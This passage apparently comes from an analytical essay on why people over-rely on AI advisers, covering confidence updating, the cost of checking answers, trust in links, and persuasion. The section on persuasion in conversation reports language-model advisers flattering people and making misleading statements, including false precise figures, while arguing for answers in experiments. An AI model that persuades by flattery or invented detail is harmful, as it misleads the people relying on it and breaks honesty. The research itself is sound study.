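This explains why people with no view of their own are easy to mislead. They start at even odds, so their confidence in the adviser's answer ends up equal to their confidence in the adviser. It also fits all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which confident people were harder to persuade. Even the students who gave up a right answer because an adviser with a perfect record disagreed may have been following the rule, since feedback had also shown them their own errors.

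The calculation works only if the source is independent, and sources that the adviser chooses usually are not. Suppose a chatbot takes its answer from the page it cites. The page will match the answer whether or not the answer is right, so the match is not further evidence. A reader who started out 50% confident in the answer and considers the chatbot 90% reliable should stay 90% confident after seeing the page. If they count the page as a separate source that is 95% reliable, they will wrongly become 99.4% confident.

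A similar problem arises if the chatbot writes the answer first and then searches for support. Suppose it finds a supporting page for 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones (both figures are invented). Finding such a page multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 54%. A page that contradicts the answer is much stronger evidence, because a search for support should rarely find one unless the answer is wrong.

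The links in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were more independent of the answers than most. The researchers asked Perplexity why each answer was correct, including the wrong ones, but still got mostly accurate pages. They picked three of the five to ten pages it returned at random. A product that showed only the pages most favourable to its answer would probably protect people less.

The rule does not easily explain the behavior of students who received no feedback in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues. They were 95% confident in their right answers. If zero confidence means a coin flip, as the paper's baseline assumes, that corresponds to a 97.5% chance of being right. Under the rule, they should have switched only if they thought the adviser was even more reliable. Yet 16% to 19% followed a bare hint, and 38% to 48% switched after a conversation. They may have overstated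 their confidence, which could explain why some followed the hints. But the higher rates after a conversation make sense only if students also treated the adviser's arguments for false answers as evidence.

### Learning how reliable the adviser is

People can apply the rule well only if they have a reasonable estimate of the adviser's reliability. Without feedback, they can learn from how often the adviser agrees with them. If the two make errors independently, the agreement rate described earlier can be rewritten, with a for the user's accuracy and r for the adviser's, as

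½ + ½(2a − 1)(2r − 1)

How much a person can learn about an adviser from agreement depends on the term 2a − 1. The term is zero for someone who is right half the time, so they learn nothing from agreement. On questions where people usually guess wrong, the term is negative and good advisers agree with them less often than bad ones do, so someone who trusts agreement will prefer the worse adviser.

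Learning from agreement is also slow. Suppose a person wants to tell an adviser who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time, with a 5% risk of error either way. They need about 20 questions if they learn the correct answer after each one. If they can see only whether the adviser agrees with them, and they are right 80% of the time themselves, they need more than 70.

Jones and colleagues removed even this clue, so students could judge the advisers only by their arguments, which provided little evidence. In the second experiment, each adviser contradicted a student twice in the early conversations. On average, students held out against the always-wrong adviser in 0.94 of those two conversations and against the always-right adviser in 0.34. This difference of 0.6 conversations per student may be small enough to explain why students followed both advisers equally afterwards.

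Strong initial trust could explain why feedback had such lopsided effects. Someone might trust a new adviser as if they had already seen it answer nine out of ten questions correctly. Four more right answers would raise their estimate of its accuracy only from 90% to 93% (13 out of 14), while four wrong answers would lower it to 64% (9 out of 14). Jones and colleagues also found that trust started high and that errors lowered it more than right answers raised it.

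The 64% may also help explain why most students in the first experiment still followed an adviser that had been wrong all four times. Their confidence in their own final answers averaged 21%, which corresponds to about a 60% chance of being right, so siding with the adviser was defensible. But this model can't explain why human advisers gained so little from a perfect record, since feedback confirmed those advisers' answers too.

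### When checking is not worth the effort

Someone who can't judge the adviser can still check the answer, but checking takes time. Let q be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the increase in the chance of rejecting a wrong answer if the person checks, L the harm from following a wrong answer, and C the cost of checking. Considering only wrong answers, checking is worthwhile when

q × d × L > C

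The experiment by Kim and colleagues provides rough values. People who opened a link spent 2.11 minutes on a question, compared with 1.08 minutes for those who had links but opened none. When the model was wrong, their accuracy was 12.8 points higher. If opening the link caused all of this difference, which is doubtful, the cost of avoiding one error depends on how often the model is right:

| Share of answers that are right | Checking time per error avoided (calculated) |
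|---|---|
| 50% | 16 minutes |
| 90% | 80 minutes |
| 99% | 13 hours |

At the participants' average pay of $14.70 an hour, 80 minutes is worth about $20. If a model is right 90% of the time, leaving the links closed is therefore reasonable unless a mistake would cost more than $20. Few quiz errors would cost that much, but an error about a medicine or a contract easily could.

Checking can also keep people from rejecting right answers. When the model was right, people who opened links did 6.9 points better than those who didn't. If opening links caused that difference too, and rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, the checking time needed at 90% accuracy falls to about 14 minutes per extra correct answer.

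Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea that people weigh effort against benefit in this way. Over five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that suggested an exit. In the first experiment, one suggestion in five was wrong, and people followed wrong suggestions more often as the mazes got harder. Highlighting the AI's path through the maze led people to follow fewer wrong suggestions in the hardest mazes but made no clear difference in the easier ones, where people could find the exit themselves without much trouble.

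People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when the suggestions were easier to check. They followed more when the explanation was a written list of moves ("left, left, up") than when it was a highlighted path. None of the 15 people who saw a path that turned blue after crossing a wall followed a wrong suggestion. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned a bonus of 50 cents rather than one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice rather than an inevitable result of how people think.

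These results seem to conflict with the finding that explanations made people adopt more of Theta's errors, but the explanations differ in how easily people can check them. Anyone can check a path through a maze by looking for walls, while a chatbot's paragraph can be fluent and consistent but still false. An explanation makes checking easier only if it shows the reader where the error is.

People also say they check when it seems worth the effort. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 51% of participants said they checked a language model's output selectively, and a quarter of participants said whether they checked depended on the likely consequences of an error. Some deliberately didn't check simple facts or matters that didn't affect them. Another 38% said they always checked, which is probably an overestimate, since only 15% of participants in the experiment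 by Kim and colleagues opened a link every time they could.

Language models sometimes make the opposite mistake and check too much. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave models 74 problems in which they could pay to test one of two collaborators before relying on them. In 32 of these, testing cost more than the information was worth, but six models often tested anyway. One of the six, Sonnet, tested in 29 of the 32. A simulated user that checks too readily would be a poor guide to how often people check.

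The effort and benefits of checking can explain how much people check, but not why they don't check wrong answers more often than right ones. To target wrong answers, people would need to sense which ones are likely to be wrong, and in the study by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people checked. Effort also doesn't fully explain why most people accepted self-contradictory explanations. They could have spotted the contradictions without opening anything, although they may have skimmed the text or skipped the arithmetic.

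### Signs of quality taken at face value

Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). According to a dual-process account of overreliance, people treat fluent writing or a list of sources as a sign that an answer is good and don't examine it further.

Kim and colleagues asked participants whether they would want to ask Theta a follow-up question. The share who said yes shows how far each feature satisfied people's curiosity.

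| What came with the answer | Would ask more when Theta was right | Would ask more when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Links | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| Explanation and links | 12.7% | 25.6% |

Explanations alone made people much less inclined to ask follow-up questions, by about the same amount whether Theta was right or wrong. Links also made people less inclined to ask, but they remained more inclined to when Theta was wrong than when it was right, presumably because some had opened a page and found that it conflicted with the answer. Many people who see a bare answer just want to know the reason, so asking less after an explanation isn't necessarily a sign of careless thinking.

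People also reacted to missing features. In written comments, 29 participants said they had rejected answers that lacked links, and one called the lack of links "a red flag". Links are a poor test of truth when wrong answers can include them too.

Kim and colleagues suggest that links may have prompted slower, more careful thinking, since people spent longer on questions that offered them. But judging from the published times, nearly all the extra time came from people who opened a link. Those who didn't took 1.08 minutes, compared with about 1.02 minutes when there were no links. So there is little sign that links made everyone think harder.

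Distrust doesn't seem to prompt careful thinking. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had seen an adviser fail four times were no better at telling its true advice from its false advice. Attempts to force people to think have had mixed results. In an earlier study that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, measures such as making people wait for an AI's explanation reduced reliance on wrong predictions, but also on right ones.

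Following the philosopher Annette Baier, Ding and colleagues treat trusting someone as not monitoring them. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, doesn't watch the repair. By this reasoning, citations raise trust because people could check them, but someone who does check them doesn't fully trust the answer. Ding and colleagues also describe citations as social proof, since people take a citation as a sign that someone else endorses the answer.

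This fits their finding that trust was lower for answers whose citations people had checked. But more monitoring probably doesn't always mean less trust. People who saw five citations were significantly more likely to check than people who saw one, yet gave almost the same trust ratings. Five citations may have given them more to look at. When a mistake would be serious, people can also monitor an adviser they trust, as a pilot does with a checklist.

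Reliance on such signs can explain why links raise trust among people who never open them. Li and Aral found this effect even though their participants, on average, trusted AI search less than ordinary search. But reliance on such signs can't explain why links reduced the adoption of wrong answers.

### Persuasion in conversation

An adviser can influence people in more ways through a conversation than through a link or a paragraph. For example, it can praise them, answer their objections and add convincing details. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label 14 features of 3,563 conversations, then tested which features were associated with success when a language model disagreed with the person.

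In a statistical model that included all the features, flattery was associated with 1.83 times the odds of persuading someone, and misleading statements with 1.58 times the odds. When each feature was analyzed separately, acknowledging the person's point of view (0.39 times) and appealing to authority (0.56 times) were associated with much lower odds.

These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. An adviser is more likely to write "I see why you think that" to someone who is resisting, so resistance could explain both the acknowledgement and the failure to persuade. The link between the two was no longer statistically significant in the combined model, which accounted for whether the person had disagreed or asked probing questions. Flattery might also be a response to people who have already been persuaded.

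To reduce this problem, Jones and colleagues looked only at the adviser's first message and adjusted for the length and content of the person's opening message. Flattery was still associated with 2.49 times the odds of success. But people who open in a friendly way may attract more praise and also be easier to persuade. The researchers say that only random assignment could firmly establish a causal effect.

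Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 gives some reason to doubt that flattery matters much. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40%. In the first conversation, before either model had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded 74% of those who disagreed with it when its advice was equally likely to be right or wrong. GPT-4.5 persuaded about 71% in the first two experiments, if right and wrong advice count equally. When arguing for false answers, GPT-5 made misleading statements more often than GPT-4.5 (84% against 66%), which may have made up for its less frequent flattery. The two groups of participants also differed, and human coders often disagreed about what counted as misleading.

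False details can be convincing, perhaps partly because they are hard to check and partly because their precision suggests knowledge. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. GPT-5 repeatedly put the height of Mount Everest at that scale at about 0.15 mm, when the right figure is around 0.04 mm. A reader would have to look up two measurements and do a calculation to catch the error. GPT-5 was arguing for the true answer, but a precise number would look equally impressive in support of a false one.

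It is unclear how much the back-and-forth itself contributes to persuasion. Conversations were far more persuasive than one-line hints, but unlike the hints, they also contained reasons. The number of messages was unrelated to the advisers' success in the third and fourth experiments, and in the second, longer conversations were slightly less persuasive. This counts somewhat against the idea that advisers wear people down or gradually build rapport, although unconvinced people may also keep talking for longer.

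Persuasive skill can explain why unsure people accepted false answers about as readily as true ones, but not why feedback made such a difference. The same model with the same instructions succeeded far less often after people had seen its errors.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

To test whether people can learn from agreement, researchers could repeat the experiments without feedback using easier questions. If the agreement formula is right, people who are right 80% of the time should come to prefer a good adviser, while people who are right half the time should not. The final question should be on a subject that neither group knows, because better-informed people might otherwise reject the false answer without having learned anything about the adviser. Researchers should also ask people beforehand how reliable they think the adviser is, because otherwise the odds rule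 can fit almost any choice after the fact.

The effects of checking effort and the appearance of sources are harder to separate, because an ordinary link makes checking easier and also makes an answer look sourced. An experiment could show one group working links, another the names of the same sources without links, and a third the relevant passages on the screen. Half of each group could earn a large bonus for correct answers. If effort matters more, the bonus should make people open more links, and acceptance of wrong answers should fall most when the passages are already visible. If appearance matters more, the names alone should make people accept more right and wrong answers, by similar amounts. The bonus would also test the view that monitoring is the opposite of trust, because people might check more without trusting the adviser any less.

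To find out what makes conversation persuasive, researchers could compare a bare answer, a fixed explanation and a live conversation, using the same main arguments in the last two. A fourth group could read a transcript of someone else's live conversation, so that they see the same words but get no replies to their own objections. In the live conversations, the researchers could randomize whether the adviser flatters the person and whether it adds false details. Each group would need both true and false advice.
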